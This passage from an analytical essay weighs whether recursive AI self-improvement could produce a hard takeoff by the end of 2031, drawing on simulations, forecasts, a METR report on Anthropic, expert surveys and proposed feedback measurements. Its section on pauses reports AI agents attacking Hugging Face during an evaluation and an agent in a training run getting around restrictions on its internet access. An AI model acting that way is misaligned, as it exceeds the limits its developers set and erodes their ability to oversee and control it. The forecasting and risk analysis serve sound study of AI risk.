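But computing power can grow only as fast as factories make chips. In the earlier worked example with r = 0.7, ten doublings of A took 11.1 years on fixed chips. If computing power doubles every year and all of it goes to running more AI researchers, the same equation gives about 5.4 years, which is much faster but still far longer than a takeoff lasting months. The six years in the simulation also start when software research is fully automated, which hasn't happened yet. If that happened in 2028, the singularity could come as late as 2034. Because most of the rise in such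 models comes near the end, the part that might qualify as a hard takeoff would probably also start after 2031.

Hardware makes it more likely that AI progress will accelerate at some point, but it has much less effect on whether a hard takeoff begins by the end of 2031. Within that period, it mainly supplies more AI researchers and experiments to a software loop that is already running.

### A new approach found by people

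If researchers discovered a much better way to build AI, they could run it straight away on data centres built for today's models, without waiting for new factories. Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, expects something like this to happen. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that an undiscovered method, rather than large language models, will lead to AI as capable as people. His example of such capability is starting a company and growing it to a billion dollars of revenue a year with no human help, which he considers far beyond existing AI.

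Byrnes believes that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that the human brain uses and researchers haven't yet found. Language models become useful long before they match people because they learn to imitate what people write. A system that learned without imitating anyone might be almost useless until its learning method was nearly right. Byrnes guesses that it would then take only 0 to 30 person-years of research to make it superintelligent, whereas he says *AI 2027* assumes millions.

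If he is right, the takeoff could be very sharp even if the AI never worked on its own design. At the top of his range, a team of 60 would need six months to get from an AI that barely matters to one far more capable than people. A team of ten would need three years, which is too slow to count as a hard takeoff. But a company that realised what it had would surely add more people.

A commenter under the post objects that a simple idea can take a long time to find. The core of a modern language model would fit into a guide of about 30 pages, yet researchers needed many years to arrive at it. The commenter also expects developers to combine any new method with imitation or existing language models, which would give them useful weaker versions along the way. I think the first objection holds for the years before the discovery, but Byrnes's estimate covers only the work that remains after the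 new method starts to show results. That work could still be short after a long search. The point about combining methods is a stronger objection to the estimate, because it would lengthen the remaining work.

Timing is a bigger problem for this route. Byrnes guesses that AI of this kind will arrive in "probably 5–25 years", which from mid-2025 means between 2030 and 2050. If the probability were spread evenly over those years, only about 7 or 8 percent would fall before the end of 2031. Another commenter sees no good reason to expect a much better approach in the next 5 or 10 years, because neuroscientists have studied the brain for so long without finding its central algorithm.

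A breakthrough could cause a fast takeoff without this loop only if people made it. If automated researchers made it, that would be an instance of the loop, perhaps the most dramatic one. The same commenter worries more that language models will invent the better method, and thinks they would have to surpass human researchers first. Chan and colleagues also count new approaches to AI among the software advances that automated research could produce.

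### Apes, small innovations and weaker versions

The best-known argument for a sudden jump comes from human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor only a few million years ago, and their brains have a similar structure, although the human brain is about three times as large. Yet only humans have built cities and sent probes to other planets. Yudkowsky, who discusses the returns on brain size in a 2013 technical report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), takes this as a sign that small changes to a mind can produce enormous gains in ability. If he is right, AI developers might find a comparable change by accident.

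The argument from human evolution is especially relevant here because the first humans didn't redesign their own brains, so there was no self-improvement loop. But the results were slow to appear. People with modern brains lived for hundreds of thousands of years before anyone farmed, and much of what separates a modern engineer from a chimpanzee is knowledge that earlier generations worked out and passed on. Language models already learn from that knowledge, so they may already have had much of this gain.

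Increasing size alone seems unlikely to be the crucial change. Under the Chinchilla rule, training a network three times as large takes about nine times as much compute. At the recent rate, available compute grows that much in a year and a half, so developers have had enough to triple the size of their models four or five times since GPT-2. The models improved a great deal over that period, but without any single jump like the one from ape to human. Such a jump could still happen at a larger size.

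In 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether an AI could improve abruptly enough to overtake the rest of the world. Hanson, an economist, argued that progress usually comes from many small innovations by different firms, which buy, copy or adapt each other's work, so no single project gets far ahead. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* points out that Hanson expected the first AIs to be uploaded human brains, but machine learning has advanced much faster than brain uploading.

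His account of innovation has held up better. Shallow and moderate changes produced most of the speed-up in the NanoGPT contest. Leading companies also tend to stay close together. GPT-5, for example, matched Grok 4 within about a month of Grok 4's release. Gundlach and colleagues' finding that two changes account for most of the gain in training efficiency is less favourable to him, but even the larger change, the Transformer, didn't cause a sudden takeoff. Its advantage grew over years as training runs got larger, and its inventors published it for everyone to use.

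Hanson's reply therefore works fairly well against a lone breakthrough but poorly against the loop, since a laboratory with a million automated researchers could quickly make many small innovations and wouldn't have to share any of them. The reply is also weaker than it was in 2008 because leading laboratories now keep many of their methods secret.

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, gives a different reason to expect continuous progress. A slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the technology itself, so someone will usually build it first. An AI slightly less capable than a world-changing one would already change the world considerably, and the more capable AI would then be competing with something almost as good.

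Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, also uses this point to answer the argument from apes. He argues that natural selection didn't favour chimpanzees for skill at science or engineering, so their lack of it is weak evidence about what minds slightly weaker than ours could have done with the right training. AI developers do aim at useful skills, and would notice and sell a "chimpanzee" AI if it were useful. Richard Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate* criticises this reply. The dispute depends largely on whether developers pursue every simple and powerful change as soon as it becomes possible, or leave some untried for years. Ngo calls the arguments on this subject quite speculative, and his own analysis moved him only slightly towards a very fast takeoff.

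Christiano has been right about language models so far. Companies have released a series of useful but flawed models, and their time horizons have lengthened over several years rather than all at once. But if few people work on a method and its early versions are useless, nobody sells them and competitors have no reason to copy them. Byrnes describes this situation, so the record of language models can't settle the disagreement. Settling it would take evidence about whether weak versions of the new method were useful, which nobody can gather yet because nobody has the method.

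Christiano's argument also leaves room for a hard takeoff, though he disputes that one would come without warning. His test for a slow takeoff is that world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. The four-year doubling requires growth of about 19 percent a year, several times the present rate, and the one-year doubling would follow. Someone could accept all this and still expect AI to go from human level to far superhuman in six months, after a few years in which everyone could see that something strange was happening.

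### How far the dependence holds

A human breakthrough of the kind Byrnes describes is the only real way a fast takeoff could happen within five years without this loop. Adding compute is too slow unless the AI uses it for research. AI-designed chips, automated factories and extra revenue could make an otherwise fading software loop accelerate, but they take years to have much effect, and they require AI at least as capable as the loop requires. They could cause a fast takeoff without the loop only over a longer period, for instance if software progress stalled in the early 2030s and factories drove an extremely fast takeoff a decade or two later.

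How much the exception matters depends on how likely the loop is. Suppose, as a guess, that Byrnes's picture has a 20 percent chance of being right. With 7.5 percent of his range falling before the end of 2031, his route would have about a 1.5 percent chance of producing a hard takeoff in time. If the loop had a 10 percent chance, it would account for nearly nine-tenths of the total chance of a hard takeoff by then. If it had only a 1 percent chance, a hard takeoff would be more likely to come from Byrnes's route, which requires a human breakthrough that nobody has made yet.

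## How fast and how soon: simulations and forecasts

A forecast of a hard takeoff by the end of 2031 combines an estimate of when AI will get near human level at AI research with an estimate of how fast progress will be after that. People often treat evidence about one as evidence about the other.

Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that AI gets near human level in time, and a 25 percent chance that a hard takeoff follows if it does. The chance of both is 0.6 × 0.25, or 15 percent. If new evidence made it certain that AI would get near human level in time, the chance of both would rise only to 25 percent. Moving the expected date for near-human-level AI from 2030 to 2027 makes it more likely that AI gets there in time, but it doesn't show that progress will be unusually fast afterwards.

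### How fast progress could go

The simulation that Davidson and Houlden ran for Forethought starts just after AI takes over all of a laboratory's research. The stock of chips stays fixed, and nobody pauses the work to understand it or check that it is safe. The simulation calculates how long each successive doubling of software efficiency takes. Before automation, a doubling takes three months. Under the median assumption that automation makes software progress 8 times as fast, the next one takes about 11 days. Later doublings get shorter or longer depending on r, which falls as software approaches its limit.

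Because nobody knows the right inputs, Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times with randomly drawn values. The initial speed-up ranged from 2 to 32, r from 0.4 to 3.6, and the distance to the limit from 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. They spread the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, so an initial speed-up between 2 and 4 was as likely as one between 16 and 32.

| Progress at the recent pace | Chance that it fits into a year or less | Chance that it fits into four months or less |
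|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years | About 20% | About 10% |

The years in the table are years' worth of overall AI progress. In the simulation, half of recent progress comes from software, so three years' worth of overall progress on fixed chips requires six years' worth of software progress. For comparison, going from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT took three years, and going from there to OpenAI's reasoning model o3 took about three more.

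The initial speed-up can account for almost all the one-year results. If software progress stayed at its new pace for a year, it would have to be 6 times as fast as before to deliver three years of overall progress, and 20 times as fast to deliver ten. A random draw from the range of 2 to 32 is above 6 about 60 percent of the time and above 20 about 17 percent of the time. The simulation's results, before rounding, are 57 and 18 percent. Over a year, the runs that accelerate and those that slow down seem to roughly cancel out.

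At a constant pace, ten years of progress in four months would require software progress 60 times as fast as before, which is outside the range. The 10 percent chance in the table therefore comes entirely from runs in which the loop accelerates. Compressing several years of progress into one is a weaker standard, and it depends mostly on how much labour automation adds on the first day. A hard takeoff also depends on r and on how much room software has left to improve.

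The simulation doesn't directly estimate the probability of a hard takeoff, but the table sets bounds on it. Suppose a hard takeoff means six years of progress in six months. The faster half would contain at least three years of progress in three months, so the probability is at most 40 percent. It is at least 10 percent, because any run with ten years of progress in four months would qualify. These bounds assume that full automation has already happened and that the inputs are right. Forethought calls the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and puts little faith in the specific numbers. The model also follows smooth trends, which leaves out both a radically new approach and the possibility that the current one stops working soon after automation. Very fast and very slow progress are therefore both more likely than the simulation implies.

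Forethought describes Davidson's 2023 "compute-centric" model as including hardware research, growing spending on compute and the period when AI can do only part of the work. The 2025 simulation leaves these out and models software progress after full automation in more detail. It also holds compute fixed, which makes its results conservative.

For *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland instead estimated how long people would need to get from one level of AI to the next without help from AI or extra training compute, then simulated how much AI would shorten that time. For example, they estimated that people would need about 19 years to get from an AI that equals the best human researcher to one that is far better. That work would take nine months at the 25-fold speed-up assumed at the start of the step, and about four weeks at the 250-fold speed-up assumed at the end.

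| Level of AI, if a superhuman coder exists in March 2027 | Median date | 80 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Equals the best human at all AI research | July 2027 | March 2027 to March 2028 |
| Far better than the best human at AI research | November 2027 | May 2027 to 2034 |
| Far better than the best human at every cognitive task | April 2028 | June 2027 to after 2100 |

The medians amount to a hard takeoff, since only nine months separate the first row from the last. But the intervals are so wide that they hardly rule anything out. For the last step, the estimated time people would need ranges from 2.4 years to a million years. In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement, because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively. Forethought estimates a roughly 20 percent chance that an explosion would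 be faster than their median scenario.

### When AI could get near human level

Forecast dates have moved back and forth by several years. When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had just moved from 2027 to 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a post by one of the scenario's co-authors. Other team members had medians as late as the early 2030s, and the co-author suggested treating the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast outcome. The group's revised model, described in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025), puts full automation of coding three to five years later than before, largely because the group had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before that point.

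The group's latest forecast reverses most of that delay. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (November 2026) wrote that they all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. That is a higher bar than near human level, which AI would probably reach somewhat earlier. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

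The biggest reason for the change was a report METR published on November 5 about the pace of progress at Anthropic. METR had spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data and staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI.

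Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). The same calculation gives 1.2 at the bottom of METR's range and 2.4 at the top. The 1.7 figure fits Anthropic's view in August that its research wasn't yet moving twice as fast. But even in the forecasters' most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 was less than 4 percent.

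They then estimated the date of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways.

| Method | Estimated date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that employees report | Mid-2028 |
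| Keep only the runs of the full model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The close agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the methods rely on about a year of data from one company. The method in the last row keeps only the small fraction of simulated histories that match the new evidence. If the model failed to predict that evidence because its structure is wrong, those histories may be wrong about 2027 too. When Lifland and colleagues also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the model's dates became later. They published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and they say the post may contain modelling errors, though probably none that would change the main conclusion.

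Outsiders can't properly check METR's estimate either. Infobae reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR also warned that the capability index covers tasks that are easy to check and might exaggerate the real improvement. It added that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that finding because its view had changed several times during the investigation.

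The acceleration is also harder to see from outside the company. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that from the public models alone, one could argue that progress was steady except for a single jump at Claude Mythos. Including the unreleased models makes that argument much harder to defend and raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times to 1.9 times.

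Some people who accept the findings still doubt the new dates. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50 percent, but not by much, and would be surprised but not shocked if there were still nothing close to one at the end of 2028. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than a possibility. He also reports that Paul Christiano, whose 2018 essay argued for continuous progress, now expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports on experts who think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027.

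A takeoff could begin by the end of 2031 whether AI gets near human level in 2027 or 2029, so the new evidence matters mainly because it makes reaching that level after 2031 less likely. It also provides a little evidence about speed, since AI seems already to be making progress noticeably faster while still well short of replacing researchers. But ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, as saying METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. If those contributions are much harder to automate than the rest, the present trend could level off before AI gets near human level.

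### Company targets and slower forecasts

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and describes its progress as strong, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has estimated about a 60 percent chance that AI will build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. A target is weaker evidence than a forecast, because a company can set an ambitious date to motivate staff or attract investors without thinking it likely.

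Chan and colleagues give a similar date. They write that some tentative extrapolations of METR's time horizon, which has doubled about every three months since 2024, would have AI completing months-long research projects by mid-2028. That is later than a straight extension of the trend would give. Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours in spring 2026, and five more doublings would take it to about 500 hours, or three months of full-time work. At one doubling every three months, that would happen in mid-2027. The mid-2028 date would still hold if the doubling time lengthened to about five months.

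Overall, they judge that full automation of AI research within the next few years "should be taken seriously", and that the path from there to an intelligence explosion is coherent and consistent with the evidence. They don't say that either is likely. They think the productivity gains from AI haven't yet reached the level needed to trigger an explosion, but are probably getting close.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, based on a survey of its panel between April 20 and May 11, 2026, reports much later dates. If artificial general intelligence arrives before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional record in forecasting contests) in 2047. To meet the survey's definition, AI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, so it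 could automate AI research well before then.

Definitions can't explain most of the gap, however. Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work as well as top experts will exist before 2028. They expect an even more demanding milestone about two decades sooner. Timing explains some of the difference, because the panel answered half a year before METR's report. The panel's members had already raised their expectations of AI's impact over the previous nine months, so they may forecast earlier dates next time. They also disagree widely with one another. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in a 2025 survey, a quarter of experts gave AI an 81 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of mathematics' most famous open questions, by 2040. Another quarter gave it only 30 percent.

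Many of the people making early forecasts have a stake in them. OpenAI and Anthropic raise money partly on what their future models might do, and Anthropic was preparing to go public when it invited METR in. Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote the paper by Chan and colleagues with academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The AI Futures Project doesn't sell AI, but it has built its reputation on a scenario set in 2027 and is campaigning for a pause. These interests are a reason to check the forecasts carefully, though they don't make them wrong. The AI Futures Project's forecasters have also moved their dates later in response to evidence, most recently in December 2025.

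### What researchers think of the loop

AI researchers have answered survey questions about the speed of the loop separately from its date. In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the median respondent gave the argument for an intelligence explosion an "about even" chance of being broadly correct. That year, 54 percent chose "about even" or higher, compared with 51 percent in 2016. Hastings-Woodhouse gives 53 percent for 2023 and describes this group as people who considered an explosion at least 50 percent likely. That probably overstates their confidence, because the "about even" category began at 40 percent in the 2022 survey.

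These answers hardly changed in seven years, but the expected date of high-level machine intelligence changed a lot. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the dates by which respondents gave a 50 percent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people.

| Year of the survey | Date with a 50 percent chance |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2059 |
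| 2023 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 2042 |

Researchers apparently responded to faster progress by expecting powerful AI sooner, but they did not become more confident that progress would then accelerate. That makes sense if they see timing and acceleration as separate questions, though the intelligence explosion argument also covers technology other than AI.

The 2024 results were already more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them in September 2026, and they came before most of the progress in automated coding. Only about 10 percent of the researchers it contacted responded, and Portfolio reports that people at frontier companies were probably under-represented because those companies now publish less. The wording of the questions matters even more than the sample. The 50 percent date for when AI could automate every task was 2042, but for every occupation it was 2098. With a 56-year gap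 between such similar questions, it is hard to take either date literally.

In a 2025 pilot study, METR asked a question closer to the loop itself, whether the rate of AI progress would triple by 2029. Experts put the chance at 20 percent and superforecasters at 8 percent. METR's central estimate of the speedup at Anthropic in October 2026 is already a factor of 2, with a range extending to 3. The two studies measure progress slightly differently, but the experts and superforecasters now both look too cautious about this threshold. A tripled rate would only just meet the weaker standard of several years of progress in one, and only if it lasted a full year.

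Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, 20 of whom named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. But technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 of the interviews. Eleven participants mentioned compute as a possible limit and five mentioned data. One company researcher thought self-improvement would arrive much more gradually than people imagine, rather than starting on the day someone first got it working. Many of these researchers evidently think recursive improvement is possible and dangerous but are not sure it would be fast.

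Social pressure affects both sides of the debate. Academics told Field and colleagues that anyone who raises the subject of an intelligence explosion risks looking like a crackpot, while company researchers said their leaders encourage such discussions. More sceptical participants pointed out that companies have reason to exaggerate because they have to impress investors. The interviewers contacted 182 people and found some participants through personal connections, so the numbers can't represent the whole field. The interviews also took place before the acceleration that METR measured.

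A more recent survey shows how unclear the idea of AI self-improvement still is. In October 2026, Cybernews asked 103 researchers when AI would be able to help create better versions of itself with little human intervention. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 26 percent thought it already could, 21 percent expected this within two years and 35 percent expected it to take between 3 and 25 years. Respondents who chose "already" were probably thinking of AI that writes code for its successor, which is far from a self-sustaining loop. About 52 percent also thought general human-level AI would require a fundamental breakthrough. If they are right, current trends are a poor guide to timing.

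### Pauses and calls to slow down

Most of these forecasts assume that developers move as fast as they can, but some developers deliberately slowed down in 2026. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. In September, after an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI said it would pause other training of its most capable models and resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

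That month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow development so that safety work could catch up. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia and President Trump disagreed. Lifland and colleagues go further and want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Public support from competitors makes a voluntary slowdown more plausible than it was a year earlier. But any company that stopped alone would still lose ground, and the American government has encouraged the companies to police themselves.

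There is little sign so far that the calls have slowed progress. METR found that Anthropic's pace had doubled by October, but most of the period it measured came before Amodei's essay, so the finding is weak evidence about whether he will act on the essay.

A few pauses of several weeks would hardly affect whether a takeoff begins by the end of 2031, unless AI became ready shortly before then. If AI were ready in 2028, developers would have to delay for more than three years to push the takeoff past 2031. A delay that long would probably happen only if governments enforced it in every country with a frontier laboratory, or if a serious accident made companies stop. If AI weren't ready until 2031, a pause of a few months could be enough.

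Pauses could have a larger effect on speed. Suppose a takeoff would otherwise take six months and involve three new generations of models. If the laboratory had to test each generation for three months before letting it do research, the takeoff would last 15 months and would no longer be hard. Chan and colleagues suggest such rules, including limits on how much capabilities may increase in a given period. These rules would be easier to accept than a complete halt because they allow development to continue. They would work only if every leading developer followed them, since a laboratory that skipped the tests could finish all three generations well before a competitor that ran them.

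## Measurements that would confirm or refute the claim

The forecasts differ so widely in part because nobody has measured how strongly one improvement in AI contributes to the next. Cunningham and colleagues propose a test that uses three elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1 percent and everything else stays the same. If a laboratory hired 1 percent more staff and its output rose by 0.5 percent, the elasticity of output to staff would be 0.5.

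AI progress keeps accelerating by itself if

(returns to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency) > 1.

These factors describe a feedback loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to the research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. If a 1 percent improvement in algorithms leads to a further improvement of more than 1 percent after one pass through the loop, growth speeds up.

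The returns to research are the r used in earlier sections. In the simplest automated loop, doubling algorithmic efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, so the other two factors multiply to 1 and the condition becomes r > 1. The full three-factor condition also applies while people still do much of the research, so laboratories could use it now.

### The calibration

Cunningham and colleagues set the returns to research at 1 because they assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year. This figure relies on steady growth, so it would become unreliable if AI's improvement of its own algorithms accelerated.

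Comparing models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a measure of capability, with their training compute gives an estimated gain of 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural log of compute. If better algorithms raise capability in the same way as more training compute, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points (6.5 × ln 2).

There is almost no direct evidence for the third value, the response of research effort to capability. Given the other two values, it must be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra ECI point must raise research effort by about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would pass the test if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research about 15 percent more productive.

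To estimate the figure roughly, Cunningham and colleagues start from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet alongside its coding agent. Studies at the time hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold uplift from using Claude. If the whole gain came over those 16 points, it averages ln 4 / 16, or about 9 percent per point. Multiplying the three factors gives 0.56, so each improvement would lead to another only a little over half its size, and the loop would fade without more staff or chips.

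The true figure could be much lower, because the fourfold uplift is probably an overestimate and describes people's output, whereas research also needs compute. If salaries are a third of research spending, the cost-share rule in the paper implies that a fourfold gain in labour raises total research effort only about 1.6-fold. That is 3 percent per point, which lowers the product to 0.19. The loop would then have to be about five times stronger to sustain itself. The technology writer Ramez Naam has argued that it needs to be 5 to 10 times stronger.

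In a note for METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration a very loose first draft. They can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### How other inputs change the result

A faster rate of algorithmic progress could reverse the result. The table gives the product of the three factors, under the same assumption that research effort triples each year.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | r | Fourfold uplift | Twofold uplift | Fourfold uplift, capability response adjusted |
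|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.0 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| 6 times | 1.6 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 1.18 | 0.59 | 0.68 |

A fourfold uplift seems to be enough if algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, but growth that fast doesn't fit a capability response of 6.5. If training compute grows 4.2-fold a year, a response of 6.5 implies that the ECI will rise by about 16 points a year with threefold efficiency growth and 24 points with tenfold growth. The observed rate is about 14 points, so the tenfold prediction is far too high.

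The last column lowers the response until the prediction matches 14 points a year. The product then stays below 1 in every row, because if algorithms are improving faster, each gain must add less capability. This adjustment isn't in the paper. It would be smaller if training compute has grown more slowly since 2024, but outsiders have little reliable data on that growth.

A better reason to expect the loop to pass the test is that research effort may now be rising faster with each point than it did on average. Suppose AI raised researchers' productivity to 1.5 times its original level over the first ten of the 16 points, and to 4 times that level over the last six. The average increase would still be 9 percent a point, but the increase over the last six would be about 16 percent a point, just above the threshold.

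Cunningham and colleagues think the figure is rising. They point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, since those two early models were hardly any use for research. They also take the 100-fold growth in the share of OpenAI's research compute used for internal coding as a sign that AI has become much more valuable in research.

The paper has another way to estimate the missing factor, which doesn't depend on how productive people feel:

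response of research effort to capability = γ × share of research spending used to run AI researchers.

γ (gamma) measures how much a gain in capability is worth compared with running more copies. Older estimates imply a γ between 0.15 and 0.3. To reach the 15 percent threshold, a laboratory would have to spend between half and all of its research budget on running AI researchers. Laboratories don't publish this share, but it is probably still small, which suggests that the loop of AI improving its own algorithms hasn't reached the threshold. The range for γ is weak evidence because it combines two studies that tested older models on different tasks. The spending share is a more promising measurement because a laboratory could calculate it from its own accounts.

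The three factors also leave out a second loop, in which AI finds cheaper ways to run AI and the savings pay for more AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop could push the system over the threshold even if the first loop is too weak to do so alone. They think the first loop is weak at present because agents in the NanoGPT contest made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars.

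### Whether progress has sped up

If the feedback loop of AI improving its own algorithms were already strong, overall AI progress should be getting faster. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. METR's time horizon also began growing about 40 percent faster in October 2024. Scores from before 2023 are very uncertain, so the size of the change is less certain than whether it happened.

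The loop probably did not cause this acceleration, which began about ten months before Anthropic released its coding agent and roughly coincided with the first reasoning models and laboratories' greater use of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI later found that the best score had risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points for models without this kind of reasoning. The public record therefore contains one jump in pace, which has a good explanation, followed by steady progress while AI took over much of the coding.

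A straight line on the ECI doesn't mean that progress is steady on every scale. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen roughly linearly. Elo is a logarithmic scale, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have risen roughly exponentially. The ECI is useful for comparing the pace of progress between years, but the shape of its curve can't show whether an explosion is under way. The three-factor test avoids this problem because its result doesn't depend on the scale chosen for capability.

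A recent acceleration could also fail to show up in public scores. If the pace doubled from 14 to 28 points a year, the best model would be only 3.5 points above the old trend after three months. That is less than the 5-point width of Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for one model, OpenAI's o1-mini. It would probably take most of a year and several new models to be confident that the pace had changed.

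Evidence from inside laboratories can reveal a change earlier. A useful threshold is whether AI has doubled the pace of research for a sustained period. In August, Anthropic didn't believe it had reached that threshold. METR's later investigation implied a speed-up of about 1.7 times, which is also below the threshold, though the range includes a doubling.

Epoch AI tests for acceleration with four capability measures, including the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics problems. These three cover little work that is hard to check automatically, so they could detect a narrow acceleration but not the broader one that a hard takeoff requires.

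### Separating the loop from higher spending

Even clear evidence of faster progress wouldn't prove that AI improving its own algorithms was responsible. Laboratories have also been hiring staff and buying chips at a very high rate, and a company that doubles its budget can speed up without any help from AI.

Epoch AI uses capability scores and data on training compute to separate the effect of larger training runs from that of better software. But better software could come from more people, more experiments or more use of AI. To tell these causes apart, a laboratory would have to compare the growth of algorithmic efficiency with the growth of its total research spending. It would also have to adjust that spending for prices, which is difficult because compute gets cheaper every year while salaries don't. If efficiency began to grow much faster than adjusted spending, AI would be a likely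 reason.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, offers a mathematical model of why speed and feedback are different things. The model uses a reproduction number, similar to the one epidemiologists use for infections:

R = χa / σ

where a is how much a gain in AI capability could raise the productivity of later research, χ (chi) is the share of that benefit that survives testing, training and deployment, and σ (sigma) is how quickly further progress gets harder. If R is above 1, the effects of a small improvement grow from one development cycle to the next. If it is below 1, they shrink. More compute or staff raises the overall pace of progress but, in the simplest version of the model, leaves R unchanged.

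A loop that has just crossed the threshold may look ordinary. In Burtsev's model, the effect of an improvement can't grow faster than ln R divided by the length of a development cycle, however fast the research is. With a six-month cycle, the limit is about 21 percent a year if R is 1.1, and a quadrupling each year if R is 2. Self-sustaining acceleration could therefore start out slower than acceleration caused by a large increase in spending.

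Feedback can also speed up progress without sustaining itself. In Burtsev's simulation, the gap between general AI and superintelligence lasts 72 years with no feedback, 53 years with weak feedback (R always below 1), and less than six months with very strong feedback. Burtsev chose the thresholds and feedback strengths for illustration, so these figures aren't forecasts. The weak-feedback case still shows why a modest speed-up from AI is poor evidence that a hard takeoff is coming.

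Measuring one laboratory at a time could miss a feedback loop that runs through several. Suppose an improvement at either of two laboratories leads to further improvements 70 percent as large at that laboratory and 40 percent as large at the other. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but if both improve by the same amount, each then gains a further 110 percent of that amount. The effect depends on how much laboratories learn from each other, so it would shrink if they became more secretive.

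The claim also implies that nothing else could cause a hard takeoff by the end of 2031, and the same measurements can test that. If AI became far superhuman within months while people were still doing most of the research, the claim would be wrong, even if AI later became much better at improving itself. Laboratories need to record whether people or AI made the important improvements, because capability would rise in much the same way in either case.

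### Experiments inside laboratories

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that experiments were now the best way to settle the debate, because so many estimates come from messy historical data. In the most direct experiment, which Cunningham and colleagues also want, a laboratory would randomly assign research teams different numbers of researchers and different amounts of compute, then measure how much each team improved its algorithms. If extra researchers achieved little without extra compute, a software-only loop would soon hit a limit.

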